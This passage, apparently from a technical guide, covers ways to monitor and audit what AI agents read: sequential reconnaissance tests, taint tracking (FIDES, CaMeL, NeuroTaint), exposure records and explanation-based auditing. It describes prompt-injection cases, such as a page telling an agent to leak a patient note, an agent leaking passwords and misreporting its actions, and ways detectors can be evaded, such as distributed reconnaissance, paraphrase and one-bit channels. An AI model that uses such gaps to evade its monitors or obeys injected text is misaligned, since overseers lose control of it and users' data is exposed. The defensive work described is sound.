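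The success rates should come from the operator's own logs. *Coherence Collapse* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that with one harness and six models, calls to view a file succeeded more than 99% of the time and shell commands 94% to 98% of the time. If 95% of benign lookups succeed, one failure multiplies the odds of reconnaissance by 16, and two in a row raise the alarm. The test would then be far too sensitive for a project whose files have just moved. *Revisiting Network Scanning Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (Alsaleh and van Oorschot, 2011) re-examined the test for networks where machines and services come and go, and an agent following outdated documentation poses much the same problem.

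The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because an agent with a wrong idea about where some code is will fail several times for the same reason. Agents also tend to look things up in bursts. In *IDE-Bench* (2026), 81.5% of codebase searches were immediately followed by another codebase search, and 63.1% of folder listings by another listing. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) found that when agents failed real bug-fixing tasks, they spent as long exploring wrong file paths as correct ones. The calculated false-alarm rate is therefore too low. A safer approach is to replay a few weeks of ordinary sessions and raise the threshold until the number of alarms is manageable.

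A test based on failures also misses reconnaissance that rarely fails. An agent that lists a folder before opening anything in it knows what is there, so nearly every read succeeds. To detect this, the operator needs to measure how widely the agent reads. *On the adaptive real-time detection of fast-propagating network worms* (Jung, Milito and Paxson, 2008) applies sequential testing to the rate at which a machine contacts new destinations. For an agent, the equivalent is the rate at which it reaches folders, hosts or tables it hasn't touched before in the session.

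*Fast Detection of Scanning Worm Infections* (Schechter, Jung and Berger, 2004) combines sequential testing with a limit on the rate of new connections. A harness could do something similar by slowing first-time lookups outside the project while the evidence is still inconclusive. This would delay an honest agent somewhat but wouldn't block its work.

### How impostors search a file system

In *Modeling User Search Behavior for Masquerade Detection*, Ben Salem and Stolfo also tested whether breadth of search could reveal human impostors. They expected someone using a stolen account to search more widely than its owner, who already knows where things are.

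They recorded 18 computer science students on their own computers for an average of four days. They then gave 60 other students 15 minutes each on a computer set up to look like a coworker's, with more than 100,000 files, at least 80 of which contained personal information. The volunteers were split at random into three groups:

- The malicious group had to find information that could be used for financial gain.
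- The benign group had to finish an urgent project because their own computer had broken down.
- The neutral group had no particular reason to use the computer and could leave it alone.

For each two-minute window, Ben Salem and Stolfo measured the number of times any process touched a file, the number of actions with a search tool, and the share of actions spent browsing folders. They trained a separate one-class support vector machine on the first 80% of each owner's data. This type of model learns a boundary around normal windows and flags any outside it, so it needs no examples of attacks.

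The models flagged every window from the malicious group and 1.1% of the owners' own windows. Models based on which applications were running flagged 90.2% of the malicious windows and 42.1% of the owners'. In *Masquerade Attack Detection Using a Search-Behavior Modeling Approach*, the same researchers also built models that use the Hellinger distance, a measure of how much two distributions differ.

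A 1.1% error rate still produces two or three false alarms in an eight-hour day of two-minute windows. The rate also varied between owners. For those who had contributed little data, catching every impostor meant false alarms on 11% to 15% of windows. More seriously, the impostors used a different machine from the owners, because none of the owners would lend theirs, so some of the difference between the two groups may have come from the computers.

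The comparison among the volunteers avoids that problem, since all of them were new to the same file system. The malicious group touched far more files and spent a larger share of its actions browsing folders than the benign group. It didn't use search tools noticeably more, probably because participants expected a penalty if their snooping was discovered. So purpose affected how people explored an unfamiliar file system. This comparison matters more for monitoring AI agents than the 100% detection rate does.

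### When every user is a newcomer

An owner remembers where the tax returns are, but an agent usually starts each session without such knowledge unless the operator supplies notes or a memory of earlier work. So nearly every honest agent session would look like an impostor's if judged by the standard of the owners in the experiment.

Kim and colleagues found that, across 9,500 trajectories on the bug-fixing benchmark SWE-benchVerified, coding agents looked at 8 to 12 times as many files as the reference solution changed. Some of this extra reading is necessary, because an agent often has to read one file to understand another. A rule such as "alert when an agent opens files it doesn't edit" would therefore fire in almost every session.

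Normal exploration is easier to learn for agents than for people, because an operator can collect thousands of sessions of similar work. A dependency update should involve package files and release notes, while a security review may legitimately cover the whole repository. The order of actions can also help. In *IDE-Bench*, agents followed a file read with an edit 37.0% of the time and went back to reading after 55.9% of edits. An agent that keeps opening new folders long after it has found and edited the relevant code doesn't fit that pattern.

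A baseline for each type of task isn't enough, because the model, harness and settings also affect how much an agent reads. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026) compared 143,209 trajectories from 125 configurations. Raising the reasoning effort of Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code from the lowest to the highest setting tested increased its average number of actions from 31.3 to 54.4, but the share of actions that read files stayed between 23% and 25%. Raising that setting would therefore trigger an alarm based on the number of reads, but not one based on their share.

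Badertdinov and Golubev used eight measures of behavior to match each configuration's results on one set of repositories to its results on another. They were right 85.1% of the time, compared with 0.9% by chance, though differences in which tasks each configuration attempted may have helped. An operator should therefore keep separate baselines for each combination of model, harness and effort level, and rebuild them after an upgrade.

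Badertdinov and Golubev also measured how much one configuration varies from run to run. When they split its repeated runs in half, the two halves differed on at least one of six workflow measures 30.5% of the time, but on three or more only 0.8%. An alarm should therefore require several measures to be unusual at once. But these figures are averages over at least 50 tasks, and a single session will vary much more.

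The operator can compare each run of a repeated job, such as a nightly update, with earlier runs, using a measure like the similarity score of Bühler and colleagues. Misconduct that was common in past sessions will look normal under that score or any other baseline built from them, so the operator also needs fixed rules for sensitive reads.

A baseline also needs testing on tasks it hasn't encountered. Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, trained detectors to distinguish normal sessions from ones in which an attacker had altered the inputs or outputs of the agent's tools. Zavrak scored them by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random attacked session above a random normal one, where 0.5 is guessing:

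| What the detector received | Same tasks in training and test | Different tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tool names, response lengths and hashed arguments | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| The text of arguments and responses | 0.99 | 0.89 |

Much of the first detector's apparent skill came from recognising tasks. The 0.64 doesn't show that a log of file names alone is inadequate, because Zavrak hashed the arguments, including file paths. Even the scores on new tasks may be too high, because all the attacked sessions targeted one model while the normal ones came from eight, so a detector could have learned to recognise the model. Detecting altered tool results is also a different problem from detecting reconnaissance.

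### Reconnaissance spread over many identities

The methods described so far examine one session at a time. If a thousand agents each make three lookups, none can reach a lead of four failures, but together they can map a whole service. Jung and colleagues excluded this case and suggested that a later step might combine weak signals from many sources.

*SwarmReconGuard* (Tavakkoli, Mohsenzadegan and Kyamakya, 2026) tests reconnaissance detection on a simulated city-government service with three harmless leaks. One revealed which ticket numbers existed, another gave counts of permits that began with a chosen pair of characters, and the third displayed unnecessary technical details. Between 10 and 10,000 identities made three requests each. The identities were scripts rather than language models, which let the researchers control their behavior at this scale. The detector received only the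 requests, the responses and data such as timing and identity, with no information about how the identities coordinated.

The researchers used four kinds of benign traffic, including broad exploration and bulk downloads, and seven kinds of attack. They trained the detectors on two of the attacks and kept five for testing, including a slow attack, one that mixed its probes with requests for popular pages, and one in which only 20% of the identities were attackers. They ran each of the 11 kinds of traffic ten times at each of four population sizes, for a total of 440 test runs and 3,666,300 requests. They set the alarm thresholds using 299 separate benign streams.

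| Detector | Known attacks caught (80 runs) | New attacks caught (200 runs) | False alarms (160 benign runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio, one window of traffic at a time | 100% | 3% | 0 |
| Fixed formula based on how widely and evenly requests spread | 94% | 7.5% | 1 |
| Likelihood ratio accumulated over time (CUSUM) | 75% | 20.5% | 2 |
| Several scores combined and accumulated (hybrid CUSUM) | 49% | 21.5% | 1 |

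In tests by Tavakkoli and colleagues, the first detector performed perfectly on the attacks it was trained on but worse on new ones. Accumulating evidence helped with new attacks, but even the best detector missed nearly four in five of them.

Hybrid CUSUM caught 85.7% of attacks by 10,000 identities and 31.4% of those by 1,000, but it was ineffective with 10 or 100. A company with a few dozen agents is in the range where it fails. Detection was also worse with a graph linking identities to the parts of the service they visited, which the researchers had hoped would expose coordination. Removing the graph from a simpler version of the hybrid detector that didn't accumulate evidence raised detection from 8.2% to 28.9%.

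Tavakkoli and colleagues also measured exposure, the share of the service's discoverable items that the identities had covered by the time of the alarm, or by the end of the run if no alarm came. Average exposure for CUSUM was 4.89%. Exposure is also useful to measure in read logs, because an alarm that comes after the agent has opened every customer record does little to protect them.

**The observability limit.** Some populations can't be told apart by any detector of this kind. Let *P_A(o)* be the probability that an attacking population produces the complete traffic record *o*, and *P_B(o)* the probability that a benign one does. If attacks and benign runs are equally common, the best possible detector picks whichever population is more likely to have produced the record. Its accuracy is

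`½ Σ max(P_A(o), P_B(o)) = ½ (1 + TV)`

where the sum runs over all possible records and *TV*, the total variation distance, is half the sum of `|P_A(o) − P_B(o)|`. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. If *TV* is 0.2, no detector can be right more than 60% of the time. If the two populations produce identical traffic, *TV* is 0 and the best detector is no better than a coin toss, however much data or computing power it has.

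To make detection impossible, an attacker would have to exactly match the timing, order and combination of requests across the whole population. The attackers in the experiment didn't manage that, so attacks were missed mostly because the detectors were weak, not because detection was impossible. But an imperfect match can still make detection slow and unreliable.

Tavakkoli and colleagues say the remaining options are to give the defender more context, reveal less in each response, or accept some leakage. An operator monitoring its own agents already has more context than the service in the experiment, since its read log can include who started each session and for which task. The operator can combine evidence from related sessions even when no single session looks suspicious.

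Detecting reconnaissance depends heavily on how the operator groups sessions. Suppose ten sessions started by the same account make three lookups each, and 80% of the lookups fail. Together they should produce about 24 failures and 6 successes, a lead of 18, which is far above the threshold of 4. If the operator instead pools all its traffic, and only a fifth of the lookups come from such sessions while 20% of the others fail, the overall failure rate is `0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 20% = 32%`. Successes then outnumber failures by about two to one, which hides the reconnaissance. The operator could try grouping sessions by starting account, by task, or by the document or message that set the agents to work.

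## Tracing what was read into what is done

A read log can show that an agent opened a salary file at 10:02 and sent an email at 10:05, but not whether the email contained any salaries or whether the agent sent it because a web page told it to. To find out, the harness has to label data when the agent reads it and carry that label over to whatever the agent makes from the data. This is called taint tracking, and the theory behind it is much older than AI agents.

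### Labels, joins and sinks

Dorothy Denning's 1976 lattice model of information flow gives every piece of data a label and orders the labels from less to more restrictive. The simplest version has two labels, with `public ⊑ secret`, where `⊑` means "is no more restrictive than".

When a program combines two pieces of data, the result gets the join of their labels, written `⊔`. The join is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both:

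`public ⊔ public = public`

`public ⊔ secret = secret`

Denning required the labels to form a lattice, which guarantees that any two of them have a join.

Software checks the labels at each sink, a point where data leaves or takes effect, such as an email, an upload or a command. Each sink has a limit `c`, and data with label `ℓ` may enter only if `ℓ ⊑ c`. A company's website has the limit `public`, so a paragraph that draws on one public and one secret document can't be posted there. The software can apply this rule without understanding the paragraph, and it gets the same answer every time.

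Secrecy labels control which data may leave the system, while integrity labels control which data may influence an action. An agent shouldn't publish a salary file, which is secret but trustworthy, or follow instructions from a stranger's web page, which is public but untrustworthy. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) similarly treats the trustworthiness of an agent's inputs and the sensitivity of the data it can reach as separate design choices. Integrity labels follow the same mathematics as secrecy labels, with `trusted ⊑ untrusted`, so anything derived from one trusted and one untrusted document is untrusted.

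Labels can also name people. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes secrecy labels that list who may read a document. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a summary of both, so the join is the intersection of the two lists. An integrity label can list everyone who could have written a document. If the same two lists were integrity labels, the join would be their union, because any of the four people could have contributed to the summary.

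### FIDES, message by message

Costa and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built a system called FIDES that applies these rules to an agent. They start from a simple version:

1. The user's request and the developer's instructions are trusted and public.
2. When a tool returns a result, the harness labels it according to where the data came from.
3. The harness adds the result to the conversation and joins its label to the session's label.
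4. Everything the model writes next, including its next tool call, gets the session's label, because the harness can't tell which parts of the context the model drew on.
5. Before running a tool call, the harness checks the labels against a policy.

The policy has two main rules. A consequential call, such as a payment or an email, must have a trusted label. Information may go only to people on its list of permitted readers.

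Suppose Maria, who runs payroll, asks an agent to compare the company's salaries with a public salary survey and email the result to Ana, the finance director. Only Maria and Ana may read the salary file.

| Step | Label of the new data | Session label afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Maria makes her request | Trusted; anyone may read | Trusted; anyone may read |
| The agent fetches the survey page | Untrusted; anyone may read | Untrusted; anyone may read |
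| The agent opens `salaries.xlsx` | Trusted; Maria and Ana may read | Untrusted; Maria and Ana may read |
| The agent tries to email Ana | | The harness blocks the email |

The email passes the secrecy rule, since Ana may read the salaries, but it fails the integrity rule because the survey page could have contained an instruction to send it. An email to the survey company would have failed both. Reading the file before the page would have produced the same final label, because the join doesn't depend on order.

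The page in this example was harmless, and Maria had asked for the email. The harness still blocks the email because the rule depends only on the labels.

FIDES assumes that the model is trustworthy and that danger comes from the data. If an agent that has read nothing untrusted decides for its own reasons to send the salary file to a competitor, the integrity rule won't stop it, but the secrecy rule will, because it applies whatever the agent's motive. Costa and colleagues note that an operator could enforce the integrity rule alone and treat any disclosure from a trusted session as intended. An operator worried about the agent's own conduct should enforce the secrecy rule too.

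Even with both rules, the agent's choice of actions can leak some information. Suppose the agent calls a tool with no arguments, but only when Maria's salary is above £50,000. The call contains no salary data, but an outsider who can see whether it happened learns whether she earns more than that. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would mean forbidding almost every outside action after the agent reads secret data.

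### Over-labelling

Nothing in the simple version ever lowers a session's label. If a share `q` of reads are untrusted and the reads are independent, the chance that a session is still trusted after `n` reads is

`P(still trusted) = (1 − q)ⁿ`

With 5% of reads untrusted, this is 36% after 20 reads and 8% after 50. Lists of permitted readers also shrink as the agent reads more. If the payroll agent also opens a board paper that only Ana and Tom may read, Ana is the only remaining recipient. If it then opens a legal note that only Tom and Lee may read, nobody is left, so the agent can't email anyone for the rest of the session.

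Costa and colleagues measured the cost on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings and 36 tasks that an attacker tries to get the agent to do. The table shows how many ordinary tasks an agent using GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking it:

| Setting | No policy | Policy with a session label only | Policy with FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75% | 37% | 59% |
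| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking | 99% | 38% | 53% |
| Slack | 93% | 20% | 48% |

With only a session label, the agent failed four in five of the Slack tasks. FIDES recovered part of the loss in every category except travel, where the policy already allowed many of the tools in untrusted sessions and the extra mechanisms hindered the agent. With a better model, OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, and its average lead over the session label grew from 8 percentage points to 16.

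### Hiding data behind variables

FIDES mainly avoids over-labelling by keeping restrictive data out of the context window. If a tool returns something whose label would raise the session's label, the harness stores it under a variable name and gives the model only the name. The payroll session then goes as follows:

1. The agent fetches the survey page, which the harness stores as `#page`.
2. It opens the salary file, which the harness stores as `#salaries`.
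3. It asks a second model, which has no tools, to compare the two. The harness stores the answer as `#comparison`, with the label "untrusted; Maria and Ana may read".
4. It calls the email tool with Ana's address and `#comparison` as the body, and the harness fills in the text.

The session is still trusted because the agent has seen neither document, and the agent chose the tool and the recipient from Maria's request alone. The policy can require those two choices to be trusted while allowing an untrusted message body. A hidden instruction on the page could still make the second model write a false comparison, but it couldn't change where that comparison is sent.

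This works less well when the agent needs the content to decide what to do next. Suppose Maria wants the email sent only if the company pays below the market rate. FIDES can limit the second model to a yes or no, and the label then records that the answer is a single bit. A policy may let the agent act on such an answer, since one bit is too small to contain an instruction. But the operator should count these answers, because twenty of them can distinguish 2²⁰ (1,048,576) possibilities, enough to reveal any six-digit PIN.

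Narrower labels also help. An email's body may be untrusted while the sender's address is trustworthy, because the mail server has authenticated it. If the harness labels each field separately, the agent can sort messages by sender without reading anything untrusted. Some researchers also work out which messages influenced an answer, then have the model regenerate it from those messages alone, so that the new answer inherits fewer labels.

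When none of this is enough, a person can release the data. Maria could look at the blocked email and approve it. In Anthropic's experiment, most paid testers approved a dangerous command, which suggests that approval requests should be rare and specific. "This email contains data from `salaries.xlsx`, which Tom may not read" gives Maria more information than "Allow email?" Her approval should cover only that email and leave the session's label unchanged.

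Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful attacks against an agent without a policy. Against FIDES, 21 succeeded with its policy turned off and none with it turned on. The session label alone also stopped every attack, so hiding mainly makes the agent more useful.

The zero depends on accurate labels, and the labels in this test were unusually good. Costa and colleagues marked as untrusted every field that the benchmark uses for an attack. An operator labeling a real company's data doesn't know where an attack will come from, and a shared folder wrongly marked as trusted would let an injected instruction through.

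### CaMeL

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) introduces CaMeL, a system that separates planning from reading more strictly. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. A second model, which has no tools, extracts facts from untrusted text. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from and who may read it, and checks a policy before every tool call.

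For Maria's request, the program would fetch the page, open the file, compare them and email Ana. The survey page can't add a step, because the first model wrote the program without seeing the page. FIDES plans one step at a time and shows the model any result that doesn't raise the session's label, so its agent can adapt to what it finds. But CaMeL's program has to allow for each possibility in advance.

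CaMeL solved 77% of the AgentDojo tasks with provable security, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. "Provable" means that the interpreter enforces the stated policies on every call, so an email can still go to the wrong recipient if a policy permits it. FIDES averaged 50% with GPT-4o, but the two evaluations used different models and policies, so the figures don't show which design is better.

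### Paraphrase, influence and memory

FIDES and CaMeL are meant to stop a forbidden action before it happens. An investigator instead needs to know which of the forty things an agent read led to the email it sent. A session label doesn't show this, because it marks all forty as possible causes.

A search for copied text will find some of the answers. Cai, Wen and Tang (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, built an auditing tool called NeuroTaint to find the rest, and give three examples:

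- **Paraphrase.** A web page tells a research agent to include a confidential patient note in its report, rewritten in an analyst's style. The report describes the patient's cancer treatment without repeating a sentence of the note.
- **Influence on a decision.** A search result states that all results must go to an outside address before any code runs. The agent calls an upload tool where it would normally have run code.
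- **Memory.** An agent saves a confidential revenue forecast in its long-term memory. Three days later, another session retrieves the note and puts the figures in a report.

NeuroTaint analyzes an agent's trajectory after the agent has acted. It builds a graph in which each tool call is a node and each edge records where data came from. When an agent saves something to memory, NeuroTaint saves the labels with it and restores them when a later session retrieves it.

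NeuroTaint checks each sink for evidence that a source reached it, starting with the test that needs the least computation. It adds a random marker to each source and checks whether the marker appears in the output. It then measures how much text the source and output share, and how similar they are in meaning. It also compares the output with small pieces of the source, because one hidden sentence barely changes the overall meaning of a long page.

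If these tests find nothing, NeuroTaint prompts a language model to judge whether the agent would still have made this call if neutral text had replaced the source. If the model's output is no, NeuroTaint reports that the source influenced the decision.

Cai and colleagues tested it on 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. Information flowed from a source to a sink in half the scenarios and didn't in the other half. This is how many of the 200 real flows each system found, grouped by the kind of evidence needed:

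| Evidence | Flows | NeuroTaint | FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random marker | 15 | 15 | 9 |
| Shared text | 45 | 45 | 36 |
| Similar meaning | 85 | 75 | 40 |
| Similarity to a small piece of the source | 15 | 15 | 6 |
| Model's judgement of the altered session | 40 | 37 | 17 |
| **Total** | **200** | **187** | **108** |

NeuroTaint also raised 16 false alarms, and FIDES raised 106. Cai and colleagues combine misses and false alarms into an F1 score, on which 1 is perfect. NeuroTaint scored 0.928, and FIDES scored 0.522.

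NeuroTaint is good at this task, but the comparison is unfair to FIDES. A detector that flagged all 400 scenarios would have scored 0.667, which is higher than FIDES scored. In four frameworks, FIDES flagged nothing. Costa and colleagues describe a rule that labels any sink untrusted if it follows an untrusted read in the same session, whether or not the agent copied anything. That rule should have flagged the redirected upload, yet Cai and colleagues list that example as a miss. The version of FIDES they tested may not have carried labels through the model in the same way.

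Many of FIDES's false alarms also came from sessions where the agent read something untrusted and then used a sink without passing any of it on, a case FIDES is designed to treat cautiously. Cai and colleagues wrote the benchmark themselves. On two older benchmarks, InjecAgent and ToolEmu, the two systems performed almost identically.

NeuroTaint gives up the formal guarantee to get its finer answers. If the labels and policy are right, FIDES will block every direct flow that the policy forbids. NeuroTaint instead relies on thresholds and on a model's opinion:

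- It treats two texts as related when their similarity score reaches 0.60. Repeated paraphrasing can push a real flow below that, and two unrelated texts on the same topic can score above it. Most of its errors were of these two kinds.
- The model that considers the altered session is predicting what the agent would have done. It also reports its own confidence, and nobody has checked that a stated confidence of 0.9 is right nine times in ten.
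- Cai and colleagues ran each scenario five times and took a majority vote. An investigator has only the one session that happened.

NeuroTaint's reports are therefore leads for a reviewer to follow up. A second model can do some of that work. When Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed the 203 scenarios that NeuroTaint had flagged, it dismissed all 16 false alarms but also 8 of the real flows. The audit itself adds only about a quarter of a second per run.

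Influence also differs from justification, as *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out. A false note in an agent's memory can cause an action without justifying it. If an agent pays an invoice after reading both a genuine order and a forged "urgent" message, an investigator needs to know which one prompted the payment and, separately, whether the order would have justified it.

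### The exposure record

Labels are also useful after a leak. Suppose that, in place of "secret", each label is a set of item names, such as `{db_key, salaries.xlsx}`. The join of two labels is then the union of the two sets, and the session's label becomes a list of everything that has entered its context window. If `E(s)` is the list for session `s`, then the sessions that have seen a key `k` are

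`{s : k ∈ E(s)}`

Together, these lists make up an exposure record. The record need not contain any secrets, because the harness can identify each credential by a keyed hash, as in a read log.

An exposure record gives different results from a list of opened files. Suppose a database key in a project's `.env` file turns up on a public website, and four sessions had some contact with it:

| Session | What happened | Opened `.env`? | Key in the context window? |
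|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent read `.env` while repairing a login, then saved a note containing the key to memory | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | The agent ran a deployment script that loaded `.env` and printed "done" | Yes, through the script | No |
| 3 | The agent searched every file for the word "timeout", which `.env` doesn't contain | Yes, through the search | No |
| 4 | The agent retrieved the note from memory | No | Yes |

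A log of file access points to sessions 1, 2 and 3. The exposure record points to session 1 and also to session 4, which the file log misses. An investigator still needs both, because the script in session 2 had the key and could have sent it somewhere without showing it to the model.

The owner has to replace the database key whichever session leaked it. The record is more useful when a whole transcript leaks. If somebody publishes the transcript of session 1, the owner can look up `E(1)` and replace every credential on the list that still works. Without the record, the safe course is to replace every credential the agent could have reached, which might be hundreds.

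The record can also label too much. If every file inherits the full list of items seen by the session that wrote it, and every session that opens the file inherits that list, most sessions will soon appear to have seen most secrets. The operator can keep two columns, one for items that the harness found in the context window and one for items that a session might have received indirectly. The operator can then use the first column to decide which credentials to replace and the second to decide where else to look.

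Storing data behind variables keeps the first column short. In Maria's second session, the harness can record that the salary file never entered the agent's context window, although it did enter the second model's.

### Reading, using and retaining

An exposure record shows only that something appeared in a session. To show that an agent used a key, an investigator needs other evidence, such as the key in the arguments of a tool call or a login in the database's log. A fake key unique to each session can also reveal use, but only of the fake key. Finding no such evidence is only weak evidence that the key went unused, since a script may have used it or encoded it first.

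Reading a key doesn't change the model's weights, so a new session won't have the key unless something outside the model has stored it or the provider later trains on the transcript. But many things outside the model do store it, including the trajectory, the agent's memory, files the agent wrote and the provider's servers.

Secrets can also end up in the agent's settings. When a user tells Claude Code not to ask again about a command, it saves the approved command in a settings file, including any password the command contains. The Hacker News' *Claude Code's “Don't Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026) reports that the security company Apiiro found 2,539 credentials exposed in this way across 1,994 public GitHub repositories. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) adds that Apiiro also found secrets in the repositories' git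 history and in saved chat transcripts, where deleting the settings file would not have removed them.

This can happen without any misconduct by the agent. The agent may have used a password exactly as its user wanted, and the password leaked later, when the user published the folder with a copy of it inside. An investigator who asks only whether the agent misused the password would clear the session and miss that copy.

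### The configuration-file leak

A November 2026 case shows how one careless reading habit can expose many credentials. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that couldn't find its configuration file during a routine code review. It then collected all the variables set on the computer and leaked working passwords. According to the TechRadar article, the assistant read entire configuration files over ten sessions and later reported that it had leaked production passwords and HR tokens.

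The story probably comes from NordLayer, a security company. TechRadar tagged the article with the company's name and with AI Scout, one of its products. Udinmwen's *Businesses can now see how employees actually use AI* (2026), published a month earlier, presents AI Scout as a way for employers to see their staff's AI tools, prompts and agents in one place. NordLayer therefore profits when companies worry about what agents read. TechRadar's summary doesn't name the assistant or the company whose passwords leaked, so outsiders can't easily check the account.

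Even so, the events are plausible, because configuration files often contain credentials. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding exposed secrets, found 24,008 unique secrets in MCP-related configuration files on public GitHub and verified that 2,117 of them still worked.

The passwords may have "leaked" only to the context window and the model provider's servers, or also to a code review that colleagues could read, or to an outsider. The owner should replace them in all three cases, but only the last calls for a search for intruders. The assistant's confession can't establish which happened, since models can misreport what they did, as when an agent in Thinkst's test made up an SSH key. An exposure record would list the ten sessions and the credentials in each, and the log of sinks would show what went out.

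Replacing the credentials isn't enough if the agent keeps reading whole files. Suppose a configuration file holds 40 credentials and the owner replaces them all after the third session. If the agent reads the file again in the fourth session, the new ones are exposed too. Udinmwen reports that agents lack institutional memory and ignore past warnings, so a reprimand in one session is unlikely to help in the next. A more reliable fix is to block reads of the file and give the agent a tool that returns one named setting at a time. An agent that needs the database's address then gets only the address, and the credentials stay out of its context window.

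## Judging purpose from what an agent reads

An exposure record can show that a password entered an agent's context window, but not why the agent opened the file that held it. Nobody can observe purpose directly, so a reviewer does better to start by asking what in the task explains the read. Repairing a login page explains opening the project's keys, but correcting a spelling mistake doesn't. An unexplained read doesn't prove bad intent, and an agent with bad intent may have a good explanation for every file it opens. But checking for an explanation can reduce many thousands of reads to a number that a person can review.

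### How a hospital explained its access log

In *Explanation-Based Auditing*, Fabbri and LeFevre (2011) applied this test to a week of accesses to patient records at the University of Michigan Health System. The log held about 4.5 million accesses by 12,000 staff to the records of 124,000 patients. Hospitals find it hard to restrict records in advance, because staff change roles often and refusing access can harm a patient, so they tend to give many people access and check the log for misuse afterwards. Typing a reason for each access would burden staff, so Fabbri and LeFevre looked for the reason elsewhere in the hospital's database.

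An explanation in their system is a path through the database from the patient to the person who opened the record. Suppose Dr. Dave opens Alice's record. The access has an explanation if the appointments table contains a row where

`Log.Patient = Appointments.Patient` and `Appointments.Doctor = Log.User`

In words, Alice had an appointment with Dr. Dave. An appointment with another doctor wouldn't explain the access, because it wouldn't connect Alice to Dr. Dave. The same template applies to every doctor and patient. Software can discover templates by searching for paths that explain at least 1% of the accesses.

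Templates for appointments, visits, documents and repeat accesses explained 90% of the accesses in the log. Most of these were repeats, in which an employee reopened a record. The other templates explained only about 11% of first accesses, largely because an appointment names the doctor but not the nurses who work with them. Fabbri and LeFevre then grouped staff who tended to open the same patients' records, and counted a colleague's appointment as an explanation. This raised the total explained to over 94% of a day's accesses.

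To check that the wider templates weren't explaining everything, they also mixed in an equal number of fake accesses, each pairing a random employee with a random patient. With the groups they recommend, more than 90% of the first accesses that the templates explained were real. But random pairs are easy to reject, since only about 1 in 3,000 possible pairs occurred in the log. The templates would still explain an access by a nurse who looks up a neighbour being treated in the nurse's own department, or by a snooper who opens a record for the second time.

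The unexplained 6% of the 4.5 million accesses still came to 270,000 a week, and most were probably legitimate accesses whose reason was missing from the data. Fabbri and Lefevre (2013), in *Explaining accesses to electronic medical records using diagnosis information*, later used patients' diagnoses to explain more accesses, so that compliance officers would have fewer to check. Internet2's *Analysis and Tools for Auditing Insider Accesses* (2017) reproduces a slide that gives the share of accesses filtered out as 95% to 99%, but the slide promotes a company founded on the work.

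### Explaining an agent's reads

For an agent, the path runs from the resource back to the task. Here is how a reviewer might treat some possible reads in the leap-year session:

| Read | Path back to the task | Explained? |
|---|---|---|
| `test_calendar.py` | The user named the failing test | Yes |
| `date_utils.py` | The test imports it | Yes |
| The date library's documentation | `date_utils.py` uses the library | Yes |
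| `.env` | The project needs a database password | No |
| `deploy_notes.md` | A web page told the agent to open it | No |
| `~/.ssh/id_rsa` | None | No |

The `.env` row is like Alice's appointment with another doctor. Someone working on the project has a reason to open the file, but nothing connects it to a date bug.

A long path can explain a read that has little to do with the task. Suppose an agent is fixing a leap-year bug. The date code may import a settings module, which loads `.env`, which contains the address of the customer database. Every link is real, but the path would explain a read of customer records as part of fixing the bug. Fabbri and LeFevre limited the number of tables a path could cross, and their shortest explanations were the most precise. An operator could allow two or three links for source code and only one for a sensitive read.

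The links also need to come from trusted sources. Otherwise a web page containing a prompt injection can tell the agent to open `deploy_notes.md`, and the reviewer will accept the page as the reason for the read. The integrity labels from taint tracking let the reviewer ignore any link that depends on untrusted data.

A repeat read should get the same verdict as the first, which closes the gap that the hospital's rule left for snoopers. A recursive search is best treated as a single event, so the reviewer can ask whether the task explains the search term and the folder instead of why the agent opened each of 200 files.

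Agents, unlike doctors, lose little time by stating a reason, so the harness could require one before each sensitive read. But the agent writes the reason itself, so it is useful only if someone can check it. A reviewer can check "the error message names this file" against the trajectory, but would find little to check in "needed for context".

An operator can also test these templates on fake data, made by pairing the reads from one session with the task from another. Suppose the templates explain 940 of 1,000 genuine reads and 60 of 1,000 swapped ones. Then they explain 94% of the genuine reads, and 94% of the reads they explain are genuine (`940 / (940 + 60)`). The swaps should be between tasks in the same project, because almost any rule can separate the reads for a date bug from those for a recruitment report.

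### Reads outside the workspace

A simpler rule checks only where files are located, regardless of the task. Arize, which sells monitoring software for AI systems, published one after a malicious VS Code extension stole credentials from roughly 6,000 developers' machines in May 2026. The rule counts the files each session reads outside the project folder and raises an alert if the total over 24 hours is above zero.

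Arize tested the monitor on ten invented normal sessions and one invented theft, in which the agent read seven files outside the project. The monitor fired as intended. The test doesn't measure the false-alarm rate in real work, where agents often have to open installed libraries and caches. Arize advises operators to list such folders as trusted. Bühler and colleagues found agents exploring outside the workspace even in runs that passed every test. Arize's sample code compares paths as text, so a path that starts in the project and leaves it through `..` counts as inside. Operators can avoid this by resolving each path to its real location before applying the rule.

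The rule would have missed the theft that prompted it, as Arize acknowledges, because the extension read the credentials itself without using an agent's tools. It also doesn't cover a `.env` file or a grading script inside the project. It is still a reasonable first filter because an agent has to leave the project to reach most of the machine's other credentials.

### A model as judge

Rules will leave many reads unexplained. Elastic's hooks logged roughly 220,000 events a day. If all of these were reads and rules explained 94% of them, as in the hospital, about 13,000 a day would remain. People could not review that many, but a language model could.

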